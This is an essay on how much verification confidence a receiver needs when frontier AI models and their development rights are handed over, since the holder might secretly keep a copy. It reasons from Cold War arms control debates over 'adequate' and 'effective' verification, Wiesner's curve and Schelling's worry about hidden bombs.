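# How much verification confidence a transfer of AI control needs

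## What a transfer of AI control is and what can be verified about it

In a transfer of AI control, or control transfer, one custodian (the holder) hands over frontier AI models, and the power to run and develop them, to another (the receiver). Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and a small number of companies train them in data centres with many thousands of specialised chips. The receiver has to judge whether the handover is complete, because the holder might have secretly kept a working copy of a model. Such a copy, called a retained model, could leave the holder with much of the power it claimed to give up.

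The usual reason for wanting such a transfer is fear of a race. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a national security priority and that this raises the risk of an arms race. States could try to stop the race by combining their most dangerous work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes a version of this in its list of agreements that states might want to check, in which the parties pursue systemically risky AI only in a single joint project. Such a project would do little to stop the race if one member kept running its own best model at home.

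### What would change hands

A full handover has four parts. The first is the models, which are files. The second is the hardware, which includes the chips that run those files and their buildings and power supply. The third is what engineers have learned about making the next model, such as which methods failed and how to prepare the data. The fourth is the right to develop further, which the holder gives up by making a promise about its future conduct.

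Some of these parts are much easier for the receiver to verify than others. Inspectors can count chips. Engineers can teach the receiver's staff everything they know, but they still have that knowledge afterward. A promise to stop developing has to be monitored for as long as it lasts. The files are the easiest part to deliver but the hardest to give up, because the sender can keep copies.

### Who might hand over to whom

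A company might hand control of its AI to its own government. The US government moved some way in that direction during 2026 without taking the models. In June Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, reported that the government might become a part-owner. In July Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By October Ackerman (2026) was calling for outright nationalisation in an opinion piece, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The accord that the leading companies signed with the White House requires much less. According to CNA's 3 December report, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies keep their models but agreed to hire external auditors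 by the end of the year and to set up internal controls over how the models behave.

A state that receives control of AI from a company in its own jurisdiction has courts, police and the power to question employees under oath. A state that receives it from another state has none of these on the other's territory, so it depends on what the holder agrees to show and on its own intelligence services. The closest the two leading AI powers have come to an agreement covers the use of AI but not its custody. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*), but no written statement from the talks contained this (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). It is also unclear whether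 US companies may share their models abroad. The administration had not published its framework for AI models in October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework ruled out sharing them with foreign governments.

States might also transfer control of AI to an international body, as the United States once proposed for atomic energy. *The politics of verification*, a chapter from a 1985 book by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the plan that Bernard Baruch presented for the United States in June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would take charge of all phases of atomic energy, and the United States would give up national control to it in stages, each beginning only when the system of control was ready. Five days later, Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order for the Soviet Union, with a convention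 banning atomic weapons first and methods for checking compliance afterwards, but neither plan took effect.

According to news coverage up to 4 December 2026, no state has handed its frontier models to another state or to an international body. To work out how a receiver should judge such a transfer, we therefore have to reason from arms control, the mathematics of inspection and the young field of AI verification.

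### Why the holder can give a model away and still have it

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The Manhattan Institute's policy paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes a market based on this, in which any company with servers can take public weights and sell the use of them. Publication is irreversible for the same reason. Developers lose control of weights once they are public, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

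A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Copying the weights leaves the original unchanged, and the copy works just as well.

Handing over weights differs from handing over a weapon because the holder still has the weights until it deletes its own files. A state that surrenders a warhead has one fewer, and an accountant can compare its production records with its deliveries to look for a gap. Inspectors can watch an engineer erase a disk and confirm that it is empty, but they learn nothing about copies on other disks.

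Most writing about AI transfers focuses on the sender's distrust of the recipient. In some of the agreements that Harack and colleagues analyse, one state gives another a completed model or a shipment of chips, and the main obstacle is the sender's fear of what the recipient will do with them. Nobody expects the sender to give up its own copy of the model. In a control transfer, the receiver distrusts the holder instead. Harack and colleagues class delivering chips or publishing a model as trivially verifiable, because everyone can see that it happened, and this part remains easy to verify in a control transfer.

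### Correctness and completeness

The receiver needs a distinction that nuclear inspectors have long used, between the correctness and the completeness of a declaration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep their civilian nuclear material out of weapons. When a state under a comprehensive agreement with the agency declares its nuclear material, inspectors check that the declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material exists in the stated amount and place, and that it is complete, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

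The IAEA's results show how much harder completeness is to verify. For 2024, the agency counted 137 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use. For 61 it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. The agency was not accusing those 61 states, but even with decades of practice and extra rights of access, it had reached the wider conclusion for only a little over half of the states that had granted those rights.

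Iran is the best-known case of a declaration in doubt. In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors visited three places that Iran had not declared and found man-made uranium particles there, and the agency then spent years asking for an explanation. The inspectors had this evidence because nuclear work sheds particles. A file on a drive that nobody has switched on would leave no such trace for them to find.

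The correctness of a transferred model is manageable to check. The holder can compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights file before the handover, and the receiver can compute the same fingerprint from the file that arrives. If even one number in the file differs, the fingerprints will almost certainly differ too. The receiver can also run the model and compare its answers with those on record. A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the one the holder described, but it doesn't show whether the model has hidden behaviour, which current methods cannot reliably rule out. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged the techniques for understanding the inner workings of frontier systems inadequate for proving anything about them to another party. Chips raise a similar worry, since a holder could tamper with them before delivery.

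Verifying that a transfer is complete means checking what else the holder has. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over this kind of check in 1961, after signing a joint statement of principles for disarmament talks. The American negotiator John McCloy immediately insisted that inspectors must verify the reductions and also confirm that the forces each side retained did not exceed the agreed levels. His counterpart Valerian Zorin replied that Moscow favoured strict control over disarmament but resolutely opposed control over armaments, so inspectors could watch weapons being destroyed but could not examine those that remained. SIPRI accepts that the Soviet objection had some merit, since information that shows compliance to one office of a government can help another office aim missiles. An honest holder of AI models would have a similar reason to refuse, because a search thorough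 enough to find a stray copy of the weights would also go through everything else on its servers.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what the other side is doing, and verification means judging from that evidence whether the other side is keeping the agreement. People often use the words interchangeably, but the distinction matters because better instruments improve monitoring without settling whether the other side is complying.

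Krass, in the opening chapter of SIPRI's *Verification*, divides verification into stages. Someone gathers data, someone else processes it into usable form, and analysts study the result. The analysts then try to identify what they have seen, usually by consulting other sources or asking the other party for an explanation. Next comes evaluation, when political leaders decide how much the event matters. The last stage is the response, which Krass places outside verification proper. In a control transfer, for example, meters might record that an undeclared building draws a great deal of power every night, and analysts might work out that the load would fit a few thousand AI chips. When asked, the holder might say that a film studio rents the building to render animation, and produce a contract. The receiver would then have a suspicion, an explanation and some idea of how likely each is to be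 true.

According to Krass, this is the normal outcome, and identification usually yields a probability that the event is a violation. His example is the SALT II treaty of 1979, which barred either side from changing the throw-weight of an existing missile (roughly, the load it can carry) by more than 5 per cent. He thought the techniques of the time might detect a change of that size with only about 50 per cent confidence. More sensitive instruments also produce more false alarms, innocent events that look like cheating, and inspectors who filter these out risk discarding a real violation.

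People with political responsibilities make the final judgement, and the measurements do not settle it. The US Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes evaluation as essentially political rather than technical and concludes that verification is "almost always a matter of judgment". Krass adds that people will often agree on what the evidence shows but disagree about what it means.

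### Why nobody can prove total compliance

Inspectors can prove a violation by finding a single copy of the weights on the holder's machines after the deadline. No amount of evidence can prove as conclusively that the holder kept nothing, because that claim covers every place a copy could be, and each search rules out only the place searched.

Arms control experts have long accepted that verification cannot be absolute. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it suggested an absolute capability that nobody can attain. SIPRI's summary of Krass's book states that verification "cannot promise to detect all violations". US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988, while defending a new missile treaty, that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". Harack and colleagues quote this remark when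 they set out their own standard.

A negative can be proved when a complete search is possible. Anyone can prove that there is no elephant in a room by looking around it, because the room is small and an elephant cannot hide there. Harack and colleagues mention this method, proof by exhaustion, as a model for verifiers. It fails for a transfer of AI control because the receiver cannot list all the places to search. A terabyte of model weights can sit in a safe, in a foreign branch office, with a friendly government or in a former employee's attic.

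So verifiers look for something finite to count, and computing hardware is the obvious candidate. The UN board points out that data and algorithms copy easily, while chips are physical, detectable and measurable. If a holder owns 100,000 chips and inspectors can account for the work of 95,000, at most 5,000 can be doing something undeclared. Harack and colleagues recommend this kind of accounting but warn that the total may be wrong if the holder secretly makes or acquires chips. Counting chips also can't show whether the holder has kept a copy of a model. It limits what the holder can do with a copy today, but the copy could be stored until more chips become available.

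### What is left to decide

Even the best possible inspection would leave some probability that the holder kept a model. Cold War governments faced the same problem with missiles, and the United States sought confidence that it would detect significant cheating in time to respond. SIPRI's study concluded that almost 40 years of experience supported no other workable standard. Whether that standard suits a transfer of AI control depends on how much one hidden model could do, and how fast.

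Somebody also has to bear the remaining risk. A receiver that settles for modest confidence accepts the chance of a hidden rival on behalf of people it may never have consulted. If it insists on near certainty, an innocent holder has to open its servers and staff to outside inspection and still cannot prove its innocence. The holder may then refuse the transfer and openly keep all its models. How much confidence is enough for the receiver to accept the transfer, and who should bear the remaining risk?

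## The Cold War dispute over adequate and effective verification

The United States decided how much verification was enough while negotiating with the Soviet Union, and it changed its standard when a new administration distrusted the previous one's treaties. Before 1969 it had hardly needed a standard. Krass writes in his chapter for SIPRI that each side could easily check the 1963 ban on all but underground nuclear tests without entering the other's territory, and that governments thought verification unimportant for the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began to set limits on long-range nuclear missiles, critics in Washington asked whether the government would detect Soviet cheating.

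### "Adequate" in the SALT years

President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the SALT delegation. In 1977 Congress amended the act that created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the government's arms control office, to require that "adequate verification" accompany any agreement. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate preferred "adequate" because it found the word less ambiguous. A few years later the Reagan administration brought back "effective".

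Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if US intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed "a significant military risk" or affected the strategic balance, and would detect it in time for the United States to respond effectively. The Congressional Research Service's version of this test also specifies a "high" level of confidence.

This standard suited the instruments of the time. Under the SALT agreements of 1972, each side watched the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as national technical means, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Neither side let inspectors in. The limits had to fit what the instruments could detect, so the negotiators limited the number of missile launchers, which show up on satellite photographs. Counting warheads would have required inspections on Soviet soil, which Moscow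 refused.

Officials admitted that the standard left gaps. In February 1978 the State Department sent the Senate a report on alleged Soviet violations. The department conceded that the Soviet Union might get away with some cheating under the next treaty, SALT II, but claimed that the United States would discover any violation big enough to alter the nuclear balance in time to respond. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, went through the report case by case in *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). It predicted that Congress would be much less likely to approve a treaty that officials admitted the Soviet Union could evade even in part.

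### What the standard consists of

A government that adopts this definition must decide how large a violation has to be before it counts, how sure it wants to be of finding one that large, how soon it has to find it, and how it could then respond.

The size of violation that counts is the most contentious of these. Krass describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosive material, which its proposers would have called adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production of more than ten per cent of the US stockpile over ten years. That is one per cent a year, or about a tonne of plutonium. Krass could hardly imagine such an amount upsetting the strategic balance, but he calculated that one per cent of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, Carter's former defense secretary, said that a president who called this adequate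 would quite likely be attacked for it on the front page of the *New York Times*.

Officials usually described the level of confidence as "high" without giving a number. Krass shows why a number would not have ended the argument. Engineers can calculate the chance that a network of seismographs will detect an underground nuclear test of a given strength, but not how high that chance should be. A 90 per cent chance might satisfy the side doing the checking, while 30 per cent might be enough to deter a cheater.

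The time limit depends on how quickly a cheater can turn a violation into an advantage. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), another Heritage paper, reports that US intelligence missed the construction of a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia for about 18 months because it did not know to look for one. The radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, calls it a clear violation in *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005), but not a militarily significant one, since it would not have helped to shoot down American missiles. If he is right, the delay did the United States very little harm.

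The standard also assumes that a country that finds a violation is able and willing to respond. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s doubted this, so they opposed the treaties no matter how closely the United States could monitor them. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* made the same criticism of every US government since 1961.

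ACDA tried to turn all this into guidance by telling officials to consider how friendly or hostile the two states were, how much risk a violation would pose, how easy it would be to respond to one, and what political benefits the treaty would bring. Krass thought these points were self-evident and not much help to decision-makers, but they do explain why the same inspections could satisfy one government and alarm another.

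The receiver in a control transfer would have to settle the same questions. The time limit might be the hardest, because a holder that had kept a model and had enough chips could use it without building anything visible to a satellite.

### Three schools of thought

Krass sorts American attitudes to verification into three schools, which he calls substantive, legalistic and metaphysical, following an earlier analysis.

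Members of the substantive school cared mainly about violations that could change the military balance. Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator in the first round of SALT, belonged to it. When the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking its agreements, Smith answered that the alleged violations had no "substantial" military significance. Brown similarly defended SALT II before the Senate, arguing that any cheating small enough to escape detection would be too small to matter.

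The legalistic school saw a treaty as a contract and every breach as important. Its members argued that small breaches showed whether the other side could be trusted, and that a country that ignored them would lose credibility when it objected to large ones. Krass pointed out that monitors who have to catch every small breach must watch much more closely and will raise more false alarms. Krass also noted that American contract law presumes a party innocent until someone proves otherwise, whereas those who wanted to apply treaties to the letter often presumed that the Soviet Union would cheat.

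The metaphysical school wanted the Soviet Union to prove that there were no violations, and did not think it enough that nobody had found one. During the SALT II hearings a senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked whether Mrs Brown would be happy to hear that her husband had been adequately faithful. Brown replied, "I suppose it would depend upon the alternative offered". Krass took the reply seriously, because without some agreed idea of adequate verification there would be no arms control. He also thought the senator's demand was impossible to meet, and compared it to Othello asking Desdemona to prove that she had not betrayed him.

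According to Krass, the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations mixed the substantive and legalistic views and leaned towards the substantive one when they asked the Senate to approve a treaty. The metaphysical school criticised them from outside and gained influence through the 1970s. Krass placed the Reagan administration somewhere between the legalistic and metaphysical schools.

He traced these differences to a disagreement about whether small military advantages matter. Smith believed that nuclear weapons existed mainly to deter the other side from using its own. On that view, a country that can still destroy its attacker after being hit has little to fear from a few hundred extra enemy warheads, so it can tolerate a good deal of undetected cheating. Others believed that a country could use a lead in weapons to coerce an opponent without firing any. For them, a modest violation could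 have political effects, and a treaty was of little use unless it prevented such violations. SIPRI's study concluded that arguments about verification very often stood in for this argument about military doctrine.

Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department at the first SALT negotiations, held the second view strongly. According to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he feared that the heavy Soviet missiles of the 1970s would one day force American leaders to back down in a crisis, whether or not Moscow ever meant to fire them. Nitze later gave the Senate the best-known definition of effective verification, which he based on military significance.

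The same disagreement would arise over a retained AI model. A receiver that expects a few months' lead in AI to make little difference can accept some uncertainty about what the holder kept, but one that expects such a lead to be decisive will want much stronger assurance.

### The case for a tougher standard

The metaphysical school had a slogan, which its members jokingly called a theorem: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Writers on verification usually credit it to Amrom Katz, an American specialist in aerial reconnaissance. The Heritage Foundation published his monograph *Verification and SALT* in 1979.

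Krass objected that Katz's remark was not a theorem, since whatever inspectors find was by definition not hidden successfully. The remark would be just as true if the Soviet Union had hidden nothing, and Krass thought its only purpose was to keep people suspicious. He is right about the logic, but the remark is still a useful warning that the number of violations inspectors have found is a poor guide to the number they have missed. If they have found five secret missiles, there may be none left or there may be 500. To estimate the remainder, an analyst needs other evidence, such as factory records, or at least an opinion about how likely the other side was to cheat. Katz's remark supplies neither, so it is a reason to distrust a clean inspection record but not a reason to believe that anything is hidden.

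The Heritage Foundation's papers made a more practical case. The 1978 study drew its evidence from Soviet behaviour under the first SALT agreements. In 1973 Moscow reported that it had dismantled surplus launchers at a missile defence test site, but the United States then found several still standing. The State Department raised this as inaccurate reporting but considered the launchers of no strategic significance. The Heritage Foundation replied that even minor deviations were interesting for what they revealed about Soviet behaviour.

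The limit on missile silos shows how much loose wording can allow. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that neither would enlarge the dimensions of its silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent. Adding 15 per cent to both the depth and the diameter of a silo increases its volume by about 52 per cent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). American negotiators said they had meant the increase to apply to one dimension only. The Soviet Union later replaced a missile of 69 cubic metres with one of about 100. This broke no agreed limit, because the Soviet Union had never accepted the American definition of a heavy missile.

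Nine years later, Dewey listed the assumptions that he thought had misled the SALT negotiators. They believed that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating, that cheating would be irrational because the treaties were valuable, and that small violations would bring no advantage. They also assumed that being able to observe meant being able to detect cheating, and they trusted a joint commission to settle complaints. Dewey called all of these assumptions false and gave the Krasnoyarsk radar as one of his main examples. The radar shows that the risk of discovery failed to deter a violation. It is weaker evidence that the substantive standard failed, because that standard concerned violations that matter militarily.

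Dewey's most useful argument for a receiver of AI models is that a wrong starting count makes a partial cut hard to verify. Suppose the West believes that Moscow has 440 launchers for its SS-20 missile when it really has 800, and the two sides agree to cut by half. The West will expect 220 to remain. Dewey put the true remainder at 400, but a cheater that halved only the force it had admitted to would keep 580. Dewey thought a total ban, which the United States had proposed in 1981, would be easier to verify because any missile seen after the deadline would be a violation. A control transfer resembles a total ban in this respect, since the holder is supposed to have no copies left.

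### Rostow's principles and the worry about ambiguity

Eugene Rostow, the first director of ACDA under Reagan, set out two principles for the new standard. First, the United States would decide which limits were strategically significant and then devise whatever measures were needed to verify them, rather than continue to restrict itself to limits that satellites and other national technical means could check. Second, it would seek provisions that detected real threats in time and reduced "the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing".

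The second principle went beyond the SALT standard. Administration officials were tired of disputes such as the one about the silos, in which each side could defend its reading of the text. They argued that unclear provisions raise questions about compliance, which harm later negotiations even when they are resolved. Krass quotes one formulation of the new aim as "a positive assessment that the agreement is being carried out". Under the old standard, finding no significant violations had been enough.

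Officials proposed to reduce ambiguity by negotiating simpler agreements or by asking the Soviet Union for more cooperation, which they called a "litmus test" of its seriousness. Krass warned that simple agreements that anyone can verify may leave out the things most worth banning, such as chemical weapons and underground nuclear tests. He also warned that demands for cooperation could turn into demands that the Soviet Union become an open society, which it was sure to refuse. Since nobody expected to remove ambiguity completely, the administration still had to decide how much of it to accept, or, as Krass joked, when verification was "adequately effective".

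### Nitze's definition and the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 was the first big test of the "effective" standard. It abolished a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles and allowed inspectors into both countries to count them, watch their destruction and return to the old bases at short notice.

A week after the signing, Nitze, by then Reagan's special adviser on arms control, explained the administration's view in a speech preserved in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He said the purpose of verification was to make sure the other side had not exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, and to detect it in time if it had. He admitted that the Soviet Union might still hide a missile somewhere. Only a right to inspect any place at any time,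 without refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee. The United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on its own territory.

Nitze argued that a few hidden missiles would do the Soviet Union little good. It could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and without these things they would not be a militarily significant force. He repeated the argument to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in January, saying that a secret force would be expensive, very risky and less reliable over time (Belcher 1988, *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, *Washington Times*).

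In the hearings, Nitze gave the definition that later officials repeated. Hafemeister takes it from the Senate's report on a later treaty. It required that, if the other side went beyond the limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States would find out early enough to respond effectively and so "deny the other side the benefit" of cheating. The response therefore has to cancel what the cheater gained, not just punish the cheater or register a protest. Nitze told the Senate he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence".

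Other supporters of the treaty made the same distinction. William Colby, a former CIA director, told the committee that the Soviet Union could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons", but not "an effective military force", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina, the treaty's leading opponent, disputed Moscow's starting declaration of 650 SS-20 missiles. He said that classified figures from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, allowed for up to 300 more, and he accused the administration of falsifying the count. Nitze answered that the Soviet figures were generally within the range of American estimates. A newspaper report in the CIA's file, citing unnamed sources, alleged that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had asked the DIA's director to lower his estimate.

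The Soviet Union then destroyed 654 SS-20s under American inspection, along with nearly 1,200 other missiles. The count closely matched the declaration, but it could not show whether the DIA's extra missiles existed. In March 1993, the administration reported to the Senate on Soviet compliance and listed violations of the INF Treaty, but a secret force of SS-20s was not among them.

It did list another type of missile that the inspectors had missed. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying some SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty also covered. The United States had not known that the Soviet Union had transferred 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. Washington concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty's rules on elimination. Hafemeister adds that the American negotiators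 had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles that West Germany held jointly with the United States.

Katz's warning was sound in this case, because dozens of missiles stayed hidden for two years until one of the countries that had them disclosed them. Nitze's defence also held up, since the missiles did not change the balance in Europe and the administration still judged in 1993 that the treaty had strengthened Western security. The defence worked because a missile needs crews, tests and bases to be of much use. By contrast, a party that retained an AI model could test it on its own computers, and the model's weights would not wear out in storage, although newer models might overtake it.

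### START and the small violations

In 1992 the Senate considered the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added that inspections should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations", even when these posed no immediate danger to American security. This put part of the legalistic view into the official standard, though a single small breach might still mean little.

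START's rules were correspondingly elaborate. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, counts 12 types of on-site inspection and hundreds of categories of data for the two sides to exchange. Up to 30 American monitors could stay at the factory in Votkinsk where Russia assembled its mobile missiles. Thielmann thought the negotiators took some highly improbable kinds of cheating seriously because many in Washington overestimated Soviet strength.

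When the Senate approved START, it required the president to compare the military significance of Soviet violations with that of Soviet compliance across five agreements. The administration's March 1993 report had 11 pages on violations, a little over two on acts of compliance and a little over one on the comparison. The administration also dropped the words "military significance" from the report's title. Hafemeister, who had worked on the START treaty for the committee, was dismayed. He judged that none of the six definite violations of the INF Treaty mattered militarily. Most involved sloppiness or disputed procedure, such as moving missiles on the wrong vehicles, while the treaty had removed Soviet missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads.

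Krass thought it mattered little that "effective" had replaced "adequate", calling the change "little more than a semantic and symbolic device" with which the Reagan administration marked its break with earlier policy. The Congressional Research Service found a real difference of intention. The Reagan administration also wanted to detect violations that carried no military risk but might call for a political response, because the United States could be harmed politically if the Soviet Union seemed to break treaties at will. But the Service added that the two standards looked quite similar in practice when officials testified in favour of a treaty.

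The record fits the Congressional Research Service's account better. Krass was writing in 1985, before the administration obtained inspections on Soviet soil through the INF Treaty and before Baker added his clause on marginal violations. Krass was right, though, about the centre of the standard. Nitze's 1988 wording is very close to that of the Carter years, and the Congressional Research Service's 2011 summary of "effectively verifiable" mentions only militarily significant violations. An administration seeking Senate approval also has a reason to choose a test that its treaty can pass, and no treaty could have passed a test that covered every small breach.

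The two standards therefore differ only over minor violations. In a control transfer, these might be late inventories or incomplete records of who had access to a model. Keeping a working copy of the best model could be a major violation by itself.

### The Moscow Treaty and New START

In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, usually called the Moscow Treaty, which contained no verification provisions. It limited each country to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads on 31 December 2012. The two sides never agreed on how to count warheads, and the limit applied only on that date, so neither could violate it earlier.

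Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that the administration "saw no need to include detailed verification measures in the treaty". He said neither side had an interest in evading limits it had already announced for itself. He also said the United States no longer planned its forces in response to Russia's, so it would have no reason to build more weapons even if Russia failed to reduce its own. By the logic of the 1970s standard, this meant that no likely Russian violation could be significant. The administration also pointed out that START's inspections would continue, but according to the Congressional Research Service, they did not provide the information needed to check the new limits.

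START expired in December 2009. Earlier that year Presidents Obama and Medvedev had promised that its successor would contain "effective verification measures drawn from the experience of the Parties". The resulting treaty, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year and simplified many of START's procedures. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, after a debate in which some senators doubted that the inspections were sufficient and others feared that Russia would learn too much about American forces.

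The United States could accept simpler rules partly because it had counted Russian missiles for 15 years. While negotiating the original START, it had worried that the Soviet Union might hide mobile missiles that nobody had ever counted. By 2010 it worried much less, because any such missiles would have been ageing and probably poorly maintained. Thielmann, who favoured the simpler rules, added that satellites had improved and that Russia was weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

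In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) judged that New START's verification had so far been "good enough" from the American point of view, and cited the State Department's finding that Russia was complying as of December 2012. But he warned that much deeper cuts would have to cover warheads in storage as well as those on missiles, and that warheads would be the hardest items to find because they are small and easy to hide.

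## The strict position: near certainty that nothing was kept

Under the Cold War standard, the United States could accept a few hidden Soviet missiles because the thousands of weapons the treaties left in place outweighed them. Ford (2010) explains in *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?* that a margin of error in verification may be acceptable if nothing within it would overturn the military balance. People who take the strict position think a transfer of AI control fails this test because a single retained model might overturn the balance. They want the receiver to accept the transfer only when it is nearly certain that the holder kept nothing.

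### The Wiesner curve

The argument goes back to Jerome Wiesner, an MIT engineer who became President Kennedy's chief science adviser in 1961. He set out most of it in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the American academic journal *Daedalus*, and published it as a graph the following year.

Wiesner started from the premise that nobody could measure how much nuclear material a country had already made. He reported that inspectors relying on physical evidence alone might be wrong by 50 to 500 large weapons. That error matters little while each side has thousands of weapons, but if both sides cut to a few hundred, the hidden weapons could outnumber the legal ones.

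For the first stage of disarmament, he suggested that each side keep between 100 and 400 large weapons. He thought this would be safe, even if inspectors missed a few missiles, because they would easily notice a secret programme large enough for a successful surprise attack. In his example, each side has 200 missiles in concrete shelters, and half of an attacker's missiles land within a mile of their targets. The attacker would need 1,000 missiles for a 90 per cent chance of reducing the other side's force to ten. If each side kept only 20, however, about 100 hidden missiles would do the same damage, and inspectors would have to be able to find a force a tenth of the size.

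Krass reproduces Wiesner's graph in SIPRI's study. One line falls over time as the two sides destroy their weapons, then levels off at a small permanent force. A second line shows how much uncertainty about the other side's weapons is acceptable, and it moves closer to the first as the legal number falls. The amount of inspection rises throughout. The quantities have no units, so the graph shows only which way each should move. Krass gives the example of ten hidden weapons, which equal 0.2 per cent of a legal force of 5,000 but 20 per cent of a force of 50.

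Wiesner's curve stops before it reaches zero legal weapons. Krass extended it to that point and concluded that the acceptable uncertainty would also have to be zero or extremely small, and the amount of inspection would be intolerable.

Wiesner did not hold the strict position. Because a country could always have hidden something, he wanted each side to keep a small nuclear force at least until it had considerable confidence in the inspections. He called absolute security "an obviously unobtainable goal" and asked only for something less dangerous than the arms race. Seymour Melman, who also studied inspection for disarmament, wrote that flawless inspection was unattainable and that a workable agreement did not need it. The strict position adopts Wiesner's link between the size of the legal forces and the acceptable error, but applies it to the case where no legal forces remain. Wiesner wanted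 to reach that point only once the parties had built up confidence or created an international force to protect them.

### One hidden bomb in a disarmed world

The question of how to verify that no nuclear weapons remain returned in 2007, when Henry Kissinger, George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for a world without them. George Perkovich and James Acton's *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008) prompted 17 response papers from around the world. But the economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of deterrence theory, complained in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that hardly anyone was asking whether such a world would be safer. He listed a few exceptions, including a chapter by Charles Glaser on the "instability of small numbers", the worry that when no side has many weapons, whichever side rearms first could win.

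Schelling pointed out that the plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. At the bottom of a well, the water would hide it from radiation detectors. He thought only the fear of a whistle-blower could make a government doubt that it would get away with hiding the material. He also thought a "responsible" government would keep some in case of war, and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same. On this account, a government might cheat without planning to attack anyone.

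Schelling expected that in a crisis, every former nuclear power would hurry to build weapons again. The first to succeed might bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities, or threaten to do so unless they stopped rearming and let its inspectors in. He concluded that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt", and he preferred to keep some nuclear weapons.

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Bollfrass (2009) replied that a handful of bombs would not let a country rule the world. Following the historian Ward Wilson, he argued that small numbers of nuclear weapons can destroy cities but are bad at defeating armies, and that destroying cities has never won a war. In the American Civil War, the Union burned Atlanta and captured Richmond, but the South gave up only when its armies were surrounded. Bollfrass also argued that only the United States and Russia could conceivably hide enough material,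 and that countries willing to disarm would already have better relations and a plan for a swift conventional response to cheating.

Bollfrass's historical argument is a good reason to doubt that one bomb would win a war. It is less convincing about coercion, since a leader who might lose a capital city could give in before any bomb was used. If only the United States and Russia could hide material, Schelling's problem remains for the two countries whose rivalry was the most dangerous.

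### From one bomb to one model

Suppose several states hand their frontier models to an international body, which restricts their use and stops training stronger ones. One state secretly keeps a copy. Before the transfer, other states could use models of similar strength to defend themselves or retaliate. Now they have none of their own. The international body has the models too, so the cheater does not have a monopoly, but it can ignore the restrictions and might use its copy to attack computer networks or to help build a stronger model.

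The copy would also be harder to find than Wiesner's missiles. He wanted inspectors to have a high probability of finding one or a few missiles if a substantial number were hidden, but did not expect them to find every one. Random checks are good at this because each extra missile gives inspectors another chance to find one, whereas a holder that keeps one copy on one drive gives them only one thing to find.

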